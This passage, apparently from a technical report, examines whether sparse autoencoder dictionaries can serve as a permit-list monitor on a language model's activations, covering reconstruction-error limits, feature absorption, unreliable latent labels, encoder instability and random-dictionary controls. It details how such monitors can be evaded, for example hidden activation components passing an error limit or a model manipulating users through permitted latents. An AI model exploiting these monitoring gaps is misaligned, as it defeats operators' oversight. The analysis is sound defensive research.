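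Massive activations could also defeat the membership test's error check, which compares the error's length with the activation's. Suppose one direction holds 99.9% of an activation's squared length. The rest of the activation has a length 3.2% of the whole (the square root of 0.001). With the limit at 20%, the activation would pass even if the SAE had missed everything outside that direction. The operator should remove the dominant direction before measuring either length, and give that direction its own permitted range.

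Larger dictionaries help, but perhaps only up to a point. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the errors of SAEs trained on GPT-4, and it fitted much better with a term that doesn't shrink as the dictionary grows. With 128 latents active per token, the formula gives these values:

| Latents in the dictionary | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 28% |
| 16 million | 23% |
| No limit | 18% |

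The last row is an extrapolation far beyond any dictionary they trained. They also found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

### Behaviour

When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from their dictionary of 16 million latents, the model recovered 98.2% of the loss but predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

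A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can score well on recovered loss and still make a model's predictions worse, because the score compares its reconstructions with setting the layer to zero. Zeroing a layer ruins the model, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Suppose the ordinary loss is 2.0, the loss with reconstructions is 2.2 and the loss with zeros is 12. The SAE recovers 98% of the loss added by zeroing, but the model typically gives the correct next token about 18% less probability than it would without the SAE.

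Those results are from 2024, and scores have risen since. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) reports scores between 0.991 and 0.993 for Qwen3-8B, where 1 means the SAE leaves the model's predictions unchanged. But such scores can be hard to lower. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), cutting an SAE's training data from 500 million tokens to 5 million reduced the loss recovered only from 0.997 to 0.995. Without a comparison in computing power like the one for GPT-4, it's difficult to say how much of the gap newer dictionaries have closed.

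An SAE that reconstructs activations well doesn't necessarily preserve the model's predictions either. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on every layer of Qwen3-1.7B. Raising the target number of active latents from 80 to 160 barely changed the variance explained, but it generally brought the model's predictions closer to normal. Reconstructions in layers 2 to 4 also disrupted predictions markedly more than those in the first two layers, even though the SAEs explained a substantial share of the variance throughout.

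*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found a similar gap in transcoders, which are related to SAEs and reproduce what an MLP computes. The transcoders had a reconstruction error between those of two alternatives, but changed the model's predictions substantially more than any version built from the MLP's own neurons did.

One remedy is to train the dictionary to preserve the model's behaviour. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) did this in a short extra round of training for a few SAEs in *Gemma Scope 2*, Google's public dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models. The new loss combined the reconstruction error with a measure of how much the model's predictions changed when it ran on the reconstructions. This should make the dictionary keep what matters for ordinary text, but it doesn't train the SAE to keep anything that rarely affects predictions, which could include a harmful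 behaviour that only an unusual prompt sets off.

### Concept coverage

To test whether a concept had a latent, Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active latents on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of each, and a person judged whether any explanation was specific to the concept.

Claude could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. The test may understate coverage a little, because it checked only the top five latents for each borough.

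Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency in the training text was slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of latents that ever activate. Only about 12 million of the largest dictionary's latents ever activated, so a concept needed roughly one mention in 12 million tokens for an even chance. By the same rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion latents that activate.

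More recent public dictionaries are smaller. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides about 80,000 latents per layer for a model with 27 billion parameters, and the largest dictionaries in *Gemma Scope 2* have about a million. If the 2024 rule holds for these models, the cutoff is about one mention per 80,000 tokens for *Qwen-Scope* and one per million for the largest in *Gemma Scope 2*. A rail company's main topics would easily meet either cutoff. An obscure step in making a nerve agent probably wouldn't, though that is the kind of specialised knowledge the operator would want to detect.

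A dictionary can capture a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues note that the latents "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. Such combinations make the reconstruction more complete, but a permit list that contains both latents would also permit their combination.

Concept coverage can also vary when reconstruction and behaviour scores are nearly the same. *Size Doesn't Matter* compared a standard SAE with versions that score latents by cosine similarity, which depends on an activation's direction and not its length. Their reconstruction and behaviour scores were nearly the same, but on eight datasets that test whether a single latent can detect a concept, the standard SAE scored 0.667 and the others about 0.81. An operator who compared only reconstruction and behaviour would have had no reason to choose a dictionary with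 better concept coverage.

### What the error contains

Reconstruction error would be harmless if it were random noise. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) tested whether it is by fitting a linear map from each activation to its error. Such a map can predict error caused by a missing direction but not random noise. In the three-dimensional toy example, the dictionary has no latent for the third axis, so the error's third coordinate always equals the activation's.

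For public SAEs on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, the map explained 15% to 72% of the error, depending on the SAE, and typically about half. Much of what these dictionaries left out was therefore linear structure that an SAE could in principle learn.

The other part may be harder to remove. In the middle layers, it stayed about the same size as the dictionaries grew, when the number of active latents was fixed. Engels and colleagues suggest that it consists of nonlinear functions of features, which an SAE may never be able to learn. When they trained new SAEs on each part, the one for the nonlinear part did modestly worse. It left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the linear part, and its latents were slightly harder to interpret.

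Adding either part back to the reconstruction recovered lost performance roughly in proportion to that part's size, so both parts affected the model. An operator therefore can't treat the nonlinear part as noise just because nobody can name anything in it.

The size of the error was even more predictable than its direction. A linear probe on the activation explained between 70% and 95% of the variation in the error's squared length. Setting the limit according to the error expected for each activation could therefore improve the error check. If the prediction accounts for 90% of the variation, the remaining spread is about a third as wide (the square root of 0.1), and the operator could leave a much smaller margin. But the probe's input is the same activation being checked. An unfamiliar concept could raise the predicted error along with the actual one, so the operator would have to test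 the new limit on text from outside the permitted workload.

Larger SAEs tended to make their biggest errors on the same tokens as smaller ones, so running two dictionaries of different sizes would be a less independent check than it might seem.

### Dictionaries trained on one domain

A general dictionary must divide its latents among everything people write about. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) instead trained SAEs on about 195,000 medical questions and answers, using activations from layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models. They compared the results with Google's general dictionaries for the same models.

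The medical SAEs explained about 15–20% more of the variance than general ones at every level of sparsity, and the models predicted text better when running on their reconstructions. A linear map could predict less of the remaining error. The medical latents were also more specific: several tracked subjects such as infectious mononucleosis or taste sensations, while some of the general ones tracked the words "often" and "get".

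The frequency rule suggests why this works. A railcard mentioned once in ten million tokens of general text might come up once in a thousand tokens of a rail company's emails, so even a small dictionary trained on those emails could have a latent for it. With less error on approved text, the operator could also set a tighter limit.

A narrow dictionary has no latents for most forbidden subjects. That could be an advantage, because an email about explosives should then produce a large error and fail the error check. But the email might instead activate a mixture of permitted latents that happen to point in a similar direction. O'Neill and colleagues concentrated on medical text, so their results don't show which would happen more often.

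The training text, like the permitted workload, has to include refusals. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier work in which SAEs captured refusals when trained on chat conversations but not when trained on general text. The operator of a general assistant can't use this approach because the assistant has no narrow domain to train on.

### Whether a full catalogue could exist

All these tests assume that a complete list of features exists and that a given dictionary falls short of it. Some critics doubt that such a list exists. They accept that models represent many concepts as directions, which a lot of evidence supports, but they don't think everything a model knows or does has to take that form.

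Some knowledge may be tacit. A route-planning program can recommend changing trains at Crewe because that route was the fastest of the thousands it compared. Its memory may hold the final choice but no statement of why Crewe is better. Similarly, a language model could discourage complaints through flattery, vague apologies, changes of subject and many other small habits. If it doesn't represent that aim anywhere, a list of its features would include the habits but not the aim.

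Other features may have no meaning outside the model. For example, a calculation might need a feature that counts the steps it has finished, but someone reading the texts that activate this feature would probably find no common subject. The reviewer would have to either permit a latent that nobody can explain or block the approved work that depends on it.

A dictionary can also list combinations of features in place of the features themselves. Suppose a model represents ten destinations and four types of ticket separately, using 14 features. A large enough SAE could learn a latent for each of the 40 combinations. Its reconstructions might improve, but the dictionary would describe the model less accurately, and it would miss any combination that was absent from the training text. Adding latents therefore doesn't necessarily make a dictionary a more accurate list of the model's features.

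A permit list can arguably work without explaining the model's reasoning or even interpreting every latent. Later layers can use a layer's result only if it is in the activation, however the layer computed it. If the result makes the activation unlike any seen in approved use, it should show up as an unlisted latent or a larger reconstruction error. Some evidence also suggests that directions describe activations well overall. Engels and colleagues could predict an activation's squared length almost perfectly with a linear probe, as they would expect if activations were sums of nearly orthogonal features.

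This reply works better for limits on a model's subjects than for limits on its aims. A model writing about explosives probably needs representations that it doesn't use for emails about trains. But a model could quietly discourage complaints using latents that are common in approved emails, and neither part of the membership test would detect it. The critics' argument therefore weakens a promise that a model will never manipulate anyone more than it weakens a promise that the model will write only about trains.

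### When an incomplete description can still guarantee safety

A theorem from robotics gives conditions under which a safety check can work with only partial information about the system. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) consider a robot whose safety system reads z, a compressed version of the physical state x. The compression is lossy, so several states can produce the same z. The set of states that share a z is called a fiber.

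Let h(x) measure true safety, with negative values meaning danger. The safety system can't compute h because it receives only z. It needs a certificate, a function φ(z) that never exceeds h(x) in any state the robot can reach. If φ(z) is at least zero, then h(x) is too, so the robot is safe.

Their main example has two variables, and the encoder keeps only the first, so z = x₁:

rate of change of x₁ = u

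rate of change of x₂ = b·x₁ − a·x₂

h = 1 − x₁ − ℓ·x₂

Here u is the robot's control input, which can depend only on z. Suppose u = 0, x₁ = 0, a = −1 and ℓ = 0.5. If x₂ starts at 0, it stays there and h is always 1. If x₂ starts at 0.1, it grows exponentially, and h becomes negative after about three units of time. In both cases z is 0 throughout.

No monitor that reads only z and u can distinguish the safe case from the dangerous one, even with the complete history of z and u. Checking whether z changes as predicted doesn't help, because the predictions are exactly right in both cases. No certificate exists for this system, because h can fall without limit while φ(0) has to be a single number.

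The impossibility result depends on three properties of the hidden variable: it never affects z, it grows, and the harm it causes has no limit. Changing one of them can make a guarantee possible. If x₂ influenced x₁, a monitor could infer x₂ from changes in z, although a weak influence would make the estimate very sensitive to noise. If the harm were limited, so that x₂ could never reduce h by more than ℓ, then φ = 1 − z − ℓ would be a valid but cautious certificate.

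The recoverable case is a hidden variable that tends to shrink. Mootz and colleagues choose a reference state in each fiber and define the "fiber defect", D(z), as the furthest that true safety can fall below the reference value within that fiber. If φ is no higher than h at the reference states, then

h(x) ≥ φ(z) − D(z)

Suppose x₁ stays at 0.5, b = 1, ℓ = 0.5 and x₂ starts between −0.5 and 0.8. The safety system uses φ = 1 − z, which equals 0.5. With a = 0.8, x₂ never exceeds 0.8, so the defect is 0.4 and true safety is at least 0.1. With a = 0.25, x₂ climbs towards 2 and true safety falls towards −0.5, while φ stays at 0.5. To guarantee true safety, the designer has to subtract from φ both the defect and a margin for errors in predicting how z changes.

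They also trained 60 small encoders for a simulated cart that balances a pole. Half had the extra training goal of keeping the cart's position readable from z. This reduced the median estimated defect from 0.80 to 0.03. The encoders' errors in predicting z didn't reveal which half had the smaller defects.

Mootz and colleagues don't discuss language models, so applying their result to SAEs is an inference. The activation would be x and the latent strengths z. In the three-dimensional toy example, (3, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 4) have the same latent strengths and so belong to the same fiber. A monitor that reads only the latents must classify them the same way, even if their effects are very different.

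The error check can separate them because it also uses the original activation. The impossibility result therefore doesn't rule out a permit list with an error limit. The positive half of the theorem is harder to use because it assumes a smooth encoder and a system that changes continuously, but many SAEs have sharp thresholds and a language model runs in discrete steps. The operator would also need a formula for h, and nobody has one for a language model.

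The cart experiment suggests that if a particular danger matters, it may be better to train the SAE to keep information about it than to hope that an SAE with a good general score will keep it.

### Passing, limiting or deleting the error

An operator has to decide what happens to the part of each activation that the latents don't describe.

| Option | What later layers receive | Main advantage | Main drawback |
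|---|---|---|---|
| Pass it through | The original activation | The model works as usual | Anything in the error goes unchecked |
| Limit it | The original activation, if the error is small enough | Large unfamiliar components fail | Smaller ones pass |
| Delete it | Only the reconstruction | Nothing outside the dictionary's directions continues | The model predicts text less well |

Passing the error through is reasonable when people use latents to study a model, but it would defeat the purpose of a permit list.

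How well a limit on reconstruction error works depends on the dictionary. In Delisle and Tan's tests, SAEs missed 12–33% of the variance outside the dominant direction, so the error was roughly 35–57% as long as the activation with that direction removed. Suppose ordinary text produces errors of 35% and the operator sets the limit at 50%. A hidden component at right angles to everything else could then be about 42% as long as the original content and still pass. With the worst of those dictionaries, where errors are already about 57%, the same limit would block typical harmless text.

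Deleting the error gives the strongest restriction. If reconstructions replace the activations for every token at one layer, all later layers work only from those reconstructions. Content outside the dictionary then can't build up from layer to layer the way x₂ builds up over time in the robotics example.

The difficulty is that the model loses ability. For GPT-4, the loss was equivalent to removing 90% of its training compute. Better dictionaries would reduce this loss. Delisle and Tan's correction cut the damage from reconstructions by up to 44%, but it adds the dominant direction back, so that direction would still need its own limit.

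Engels and colleagues suggest giving SAEs a small linear channel to carry some of what the latents miss. This might make deletion less damaging, but nobody would have reviewed the directions the channel carried, so it would have to count as part of the error under a permit list.

For the rail company, deletion with a dictionary trained on its own emails seems worth trying first, because losing some general knowledge may not matter. For a general assistant, that loss would probably be unacceptable with current dictionaries, so its operator would have to use a limit instead and accept that fairly large unlisted components can pass.

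## Checking that each feature means what its label says

Reviewers usually label a latent by reading the texts on which it is most active. Those texts show what activates the latent, but they don't show two things a permit list depends on: where the latent fails to activate when it should, and what else its direction carries into later layers.

### One label, several latents

Spelling is a convenient test of labels, because nobody disputes which letter a word starts with. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for first-letter latents in Google's public dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B. In one dictionary, they found that latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and latent 7657 on tokens that start with a capital "L". This is feature splitting, since a smaller dictionary may cover both with a single latent.

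One automatic method for finding splits trains a classifier on the best single latent for a letter, then on the best two, and so on. An extra latent counts as part of a split if it raises F1 by more than 0.03. Splits were more common in dictionaries that use fewer latents per token.

Both L latents are easy to recognise, so splitting does little harm until the operator changes dictionaries. Suppose a permit list for a small dictionary contains "starts with L", and the operator moves to a larger dictionary by replacing each entry with the new latent whose direction is closest. If that latent is 7112, the system passes "london" and blocks "London". So the operator has to record the approved workload again and review the result. Much of that review will cover familiar concepts. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) cites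 a finding that when researchers doubled a dictionary, only a third of the latents in the larger one represented new concepts, and the rest were variations on the old ones.

Splitting can also help. If "payments" splits into "refunds" and "card numbers", the operator can permit the first without the second.

### How the sparsity penalty produces absorption

Feature absorption is harder to spot because the general latent remains and its label still looks right. Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with artificial activations made from four perpendicular features in a 50-dimensional space. Feature 0 was present 25% of the time, and the other three were each present 5% of the time. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents learned one latent for each feature.

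The researchers then made feature 1 occur only when feature 0 was present, just as the word "short" always starts with S. The latent for feature 0 no longer fired when feature 1 was present, and the direction of the latent for feature 1 became a mixture of both features' directions.

The reason is in the loss. Let f₀ and f₁ be the two feature directions, each of length 1, and let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. When both features are present, the SAE can use

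- latent 0, with direction f₀ and strength 1 − δ
- latent 1, with direction f₁ + δf₀ and strength 1

The sum is (1 − δ)f₀ + f₁ + δf₀, which equals f₀ + f₁ for any δ. Absorption therefore adds no reconstruction error. But the strengths add up to 2 − δ, so the sparsity penalty is lowest when δ is 1 and latent 0 does not activate. In the toy model, both features are present 5% of the time and feature 0 is present alone 20% of the time, so full absorption lowers the average total strength from 0.30 to 0.25.

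Many SAEs require every latent's direction to have length 1. Latent 1 then needs a strength of √2, or about 1.41, to carry both features. Absorption still lowers the average total, from 0.30 to 0.27.

Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of feature 0 varied a little, its latent fired at 0.22 if both features had a strength of 1, and did not fire if feature 0's strength dropped to 0.75. An operator who ignores weakly active latents to reduce false blocks would also miss the case where the latent fired at 0.22.

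Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives the more general result that, under this kind of penalty, an optimal dictionary never contains a latent that is active only when another one is. For example, it can't contain both a "labrador" latent and a "dog" latent that fires on all dogs. The "dog" latent must either be replaced by latents for individual breeds or be narrowed to "dogs other than labradors".

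### The word "short"

Chanin and colleagues found that latent 6510 in layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B looks like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fires on a series of S words but not on "short", although the model can spell "short" and a linear probe on the same activation detects the S. Latent 1085, which fires on variants of "short", is active instead.

Latent 1085's direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle), about a fifth of latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the probe's "starts with S" direction to the activation.

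The model uses that contribution. Setting latent 1085 to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than removing any other latent did. Once the part of latent 1085 along the probe's direction was removed, setting the rest to zero had no significant effect. A reviewer reading example texts would have labelled the latent "short" and had no reason to suspect that it also carried information about spelling.

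A latent that tracks a meaning can also fail to fire on a word that has its own latent. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs of several sizes on a small language model trained on children's stories. In the SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as Lily and Sue. In the SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent.

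### How common absorption is, and which designs reduce it

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and some they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in larger SAEs and in those with fewer active latents per token. They probably undercounted it, because they counted a case only if none of the general latents activated and one specific latent had a much larger effect than any other.

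Large dictionaries are therefore a mixed blessing. They are more likely to have latents for rare concepts, but their general latents have more gaps.

Bussmann and colleagues propose the Matryoshka SAE, which trains several nested dictionaries at once. Each dictionary contains all the latents of the smaller ones and has to reconstruct the activation on its own. General latents tend to end up in the smallest dictionary, which can't use the specific ones outside it.

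The toy model shows why this helps. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains latent 0 but not latent 1. When both features are present, that dictionary can reconstruct only (1 − δ)f₀, so its squared error is 1 + δ². Absorption now adds δ² to the error and reduces the penalty by only λδ, so the total loss is lowest at δ = λ/2. Chanin and colleagues used a λ of 0.00003, so almost no absorption would remain. The argument doesn't apply when a general latent and a specific one are in the same small dictionary.

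*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) compared seven SAE designs using more than 200 SAEs. Its absorption score also counts partial absorption and cases where several latents together absorb a feature. For each token, the score takes each latent's contribution along the probe's direction and divides the specific latents' contribution by the total from specific and general latents. If a general latent contributes 2 and a specific one 4, the score is 0.67.

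Matryoshka SAEs had the best absorption scores on Gemma-2-2B. Karvonen and colleagues report that hierarchical designs led by 30–40% on absorption and on a test of removing unwanted correlations. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, absorption worsened for every other design but only slightly for Matryoshka. The advantage was clearest with 40 to 200 active latents per token. Above 200, Matryoshka was often no better than the other designs.

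Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct activations less accurately than the best standard designs, so an operator who chose one would have to set a looser limit on reconstruction error. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) found the same trade-off on artificial data, where Matryoshka latents matched the known features best despite poor reconstruction. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a later variant that freezes part of the encoder after earlier training runs. This variant did as well as or better than the original on absorption, but its latents became much harder to explain automatically when few were active.

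Most of these absorption scores come from spelling tasks. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test to families of concepts, which are closer to what a specification would contain.

### What absorption does to a ban list and a permit list

Under a ban list, absorption causes misses. If the list bans "weapons" and a "crossbow" latent has absorbed that direction, text about crossbows can pass because the "weapons" latent does not activate. The operator could ban "crossbow" too, but would first have to find the gap, and there may be many other gaps like it.

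A permit list can fail in the opposite way. Suppose the rail company's reviewer removes a general latent for requesting personal information, because phishing depends on it, but keeps one for booking references. In the training text, booking references may appear mostly in requests for them, so the permitted latent could have absorbed part of the removed latent's direction. If so, later layers receive both concepts whenever the permitted latent fires, and the latent check still passes.

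This may be harmless in an ordinary email, since the company does want to ask for booking references. But the reviewer now falsely believes that the model can't represent a request for personal information without triggering a block, so any safety argument that relies on that belief fails.

Absorption also causes false blocks. If the list contains latent 6510 but not 1085, it permits words starting with S and blocks "short".

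### Auditing the permitted latents

The SAEBench score suggests a way to look for forbidden concepts inside permitted latents. For each forbidden concept, the operator trains a linear probe on the original activations and scales its direction p to length 1. Let dᵢ be the direction of permitted latent i, also of length 1, and aᵢ its typical strength when active. Its contribution to the forbidden concept is

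cᵢ = aᵢ(dᵢ · p)

Suppose "starts with S" were forbidden. The alignments for the first two latents below are close to the measured ones, but the strengths and the third row are invented:

| Latent | Alignment with the probe | Typical strength | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6510, "starts with S" | 0.60 | 10 | 6.0 |
| 1085, "short" | 0.12 | 50 | 6.0 |
| An unrelated latent | 0.02 | 20 | 0.4 |

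A reviewer who looked only at alignment might investigate just the latents above 0.3 and miss latent 1085. Multiplying its alignment by its typical strength shows that it carries as much of the forbidden concept as the latent named after that concept. A high percentile is a safer measure of typical strength than an average, because a latent that is usually weak may sometimes fire strongly.

To decide which contributions are too large, the operator can compare them with the probe's reading on real examples of the forbidden concept. If the probe usually reads 8 on those examples, a contribution of 6 is alarming and 0.4 is not. Checking 16,000 latents against 50 probes takes 800,000 such multiplications, which a computer can do almost instantly.

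A large contribution doesn't prove that the model uses the concept, so the operator next repeats the experiment that Chanin and colleagues ran on "short". The operator sets the latent to zero, then runs the test again after removing the probe's direction from the latent. If the first change affects the relevant behaviour and the second doesn't, the latent carries the forbidden concept. The operator can then remove the latent from the list, cap its strength, or keep it and record the exception.

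Auditing latents one at a time will miss a concept spread thinly over many of them, because fifteen active latents contributing 0.4 each also add up to 6. The simplest remedy is to run the probe on the whole activation while the model is running, which effectively adds a ban list to the permit list.

Like any ban list, the audit covers only concepts that somebody has named, so it can't show whether the permit list catches the others.

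### Setting the number of active latents

Anyone who trains an SAE has to choose how many latents it may use per token, and the wrong number can make the labels inaccurate. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested this on artificial data with five features, on average two of them present. Feature 0 tended to occur with each of the other four, which were otherwise unrelated. An SAE allowed an average of two active latents learned all five features correctly. With an average of 1.8, the latents for the other four features each included some of feature 0's direction. When feature 0 instead tended to be absent when the others were present, those latents included some of the opposite of feature 0's direction.

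Unlike absorption, this doesn't require one concept to imply the other. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso imagine a "French poetry" latent with a negative component of Harry Potter, only because the two rarely appear together. A reviewer who read the label would have no reason to suspect that component.

Training encourages these mistakes. In an experiment with 50 features, about 11 of them present at a time, an SAE was limited to five active latents. It learned a dictionary that mixed features together, with a mean squared error of 2.73. A dictionary of the true features, also limited to five active latents, had an error of 4.88, so an operator who chose the SAE with the lower error would pick the wrong one. Allowing too few active latents affected every latent in the dictionary, while allowing too many still left many correct.

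On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, latents detected known concepts best when about 200 were active per token. Many public SAEs use fewer than 100. Weng and colleagues also found the most safety latents at 200, in a different model. With a permit list, though, more active latents mean more chances of a false block. When the number active per token rises from 60 to 200, the tolerable rate of active latents being wrongly left off the list falls from about 3 in 10 million to 1 in 10 million.

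Chanin and Garriga-Alonso offer a test that needs no labelled concepts. It averages the absolute cosine similarity across all pairs of latent directions. Latents that have picked up pieces of the same features will be more alike, so a high average is a warning of this mixing. In artificial data, the average was lowest at the correct setting. In one layer of Gemma-2-2B, it was nearly flat over a wide range of settings, so the test is better at ruling out bad settings than at finding the best one.

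The number of active latents may also determine whether general latents remain in large dictionaries. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn text into vectors for tasks such as search. As the dictionaries grew, the best latent for words starting with "a" became less accurate, then recovered at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when the researchers gave the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest.

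Dorrell's analysis, by contrast, implies that splitting can continue until each data point has its own latent. The two results assume different rules. Dorrell studies a penalty on total strength, and replacing two latents with one always lowers that penalty. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg fix the number of active latents, so a general latent adds no penalty if there is room for it within that number. An operator who wants general concepts to stay visible should therefore prefer a large fixed number of active latents.

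### Labels that fail on unfamiliar text

A label can be accurate on the text the reviewer read and wrong on other text. Dorrell took a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2 small's activations on English web pages, and checked whether pairs of its latents met the conditions for an optimal dictionary. None of 14 million pairs violated the conditions on English web pages, and none did on English Wikipedia. Some pairs did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code.

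One latent that responded to islands and beaches on web pages also fired inside nested indentation in code. Another, which responded to French loan words in English, was also active across much of French Wikipedia. If a travel company checked the first latent on holiday emails and permitted it as "islands and beaches", it would also permit part of whatever the model represents when it writes nested code.

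Counting such violations could help an operator notice that the dictionary no longer suits the incoming text. The count requires no labels, but it does require a batch of text, so the operator can't use it to decide whether to block a single reply.

### One activation that passes and fails the same list

We have so far assumed that each activation has one set of active latents, however badly labelled. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that this set can depend on an arbitrary choice of encoder. For some dictionaries, every encoder, however accurate, has an alternative that uses the same dictionary, stays within the limit on active latents and is at least as accurate, but activates different latents on some inputs (Theorem 3.2).

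Their construction works in two dimensions. Take a dictionary with four latents:

- "refunds", with direction (1, 0)
- "complaints", with direction (0, 1)
- "lawsuits", with direction (0.8, 0.6)
- "threats", with direction (0.6, 0.8)

The permit list contains only "refunds" and "complaints", and each encoder may use two latents. For the activation (7, 7), the results are:

| Encoder | Active latents | Reconstruction | Latent check |
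|---|---|---|---|
| A | "refunds" at 7, "complaints" at 7 | (7, 7) | passes |
| B | "lawsuits" at 5, "threats" at 5 | (7, 7) | fails |

Both reconstructions are perfect, so the error check can't distinguish them. A penalty on total strength would favour B, with a total of 10 against 14. But a TopK SAE keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents and has no such penalty, so its training loss would favour neither.

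Once the operator freezes the encoder, a given activation always produces the same decision, but an accident of training may determine whether that decision is to pass or to block. In this example, nothing about the activation makes "refunds and complaints" a truer description than "lawsuits and threats".

The theorem shows that such dictionaries exist, not that every real one is like this. Nelson and colleagues also prove that separate training runs should arrive at nearly the same latents and strengths if reconstruction error is low, the data is varied enough, and latents that fire on the same or related inputs have nearly orthogonal directions.

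They tried to bring real SAEs closer to those conditions with three changes. One lets latents have negative strengths, so the dictionary doesn't need separate latents for opposite directions. Another penalises overlap between the directions of latents that might fire together. The last replaces the single-step encoder with one that refines its output in five steps.

To test them, they trained several SAEs with different random starting points on the small model Pythia-160M, each with 4,096 latents and 40 active per token. They matched the latents of each pair of SAEs by direction and measured how far the active sets overlapped. Converted into numbers of latents, the overlaps are roughly:

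| SAE | Reconstruction error | Active latents shared, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.166 | 23 |
| With negative strengths | 0.177 | 31 |
| With negative strengths and less overlap | 0.179 | 28 |
| With all three changes | 0.148 | 22 |

Allowing negative strengths brought most of the gain in stability. The version with all three changes had the lowest error, and its latents' strengths agreed better than the standard SAE's, but the set of active latents was no more consistent. On artificial data the same version was almost perfectly consistent, so the theory works where its assumptions hold. No version gives a permit list both low error and stable latents on this language model. Negative strengths would also complicate the list, because each latent could represent two opposite things and a reviewer would have to approve each sign separately.

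### Retraining the dictionary

Paulo and Belrose drew attention to this instability in 2025, showing that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. By Nelson and colleagues' figures, about 17 of the 40 latents active on a token in one run of a standard TopK SAE have no active counterpart in the other. Some of the 17 would be on the permit list anyway because of other approved text. But an operator can't assume that a list reviewed for one dictionary will work with its replacement, even if only the random starting point has changed.

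Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found more stability than this suggests, at least for common features. About 70% of the directions in their SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in every larger SAE. Between SAEs trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of directions matched. With principal component analysis, an older way of finding directions in data, the figure was usually about 1% and never more than 15%. Features that were common in the text were more likely to persist.

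Two directions counted as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees between them. Two matching latents could therefore carry quite different amounts of a forbidden concept, so the operator would have to repeat the audit after retraining. The models tested produce vectors for search rather than text, so the results may not carry over to a chat model.

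The operator cares whether the decisions agree, which is easy to measure. The rail company could train three dictionaries from different starting points, build a permit list for each from the same workload, and run all three lists on new emails. If the lists often differ in what they block, the decisions depend on the starting point as much as on the emails.

### Comparing the dictionary with a random one

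Korznikov and colleagues questioned whether good test scores show that a dictionary has found real features. They trained SAEs with some parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. In one version, the latents' directions were random and never changed. In another, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. A third version fixed the part of the encoder that determines which inputs a latent responds to.

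The researchers trained these on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B and compared them with ordinary SAEs. On the standard tests, the scores were close:

| Test | Partly random SAEs | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Latents match their automatic explanations | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| A few latents can detect a known concept | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing latents changes one fact and leaves others alone | 0.73 | 0.72 |

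The second row is a particular problem for labelling latents. If a latent with a largely random direction can get a good explanation score, a good score doesn't show that the model has a feature in that direction.

However, the baselines are only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a component of 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, and latent 1085 clearly affected spelling with an alignment of only 0.12. In the version with fixed directions, training still determines when each latent fires, which is what the explanation test measures. The results are therefore stronger evidence against the tests than against the SAEs.

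More direct evidence comes from Korznikov and colleagues' tests of SAEs on artificial data. When some features were much rarer than others, most of the SAEs found no more than 9% of the known features, though the TopK design found 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them, while a closely related design, BatchTopK, found just three out of 3,200. The features could clearly be found, but the results depended heavily on the design. With unequal frequencies, all four designs mainly found the most common features, which fits Peng, Kleinberg and Garg's finding that common features are the most stable.

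An operator can use the random baselines as a control. The rail company would build one permit list from its real dictionary and another from a dictionary with random directions, using the same emails and rules. If the first list blocks no more forbidden text than the second at the same rate of false blocks, the learned directions don't improve the boundary, even if their labels look sensible.

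## Keeping a running model inside the region

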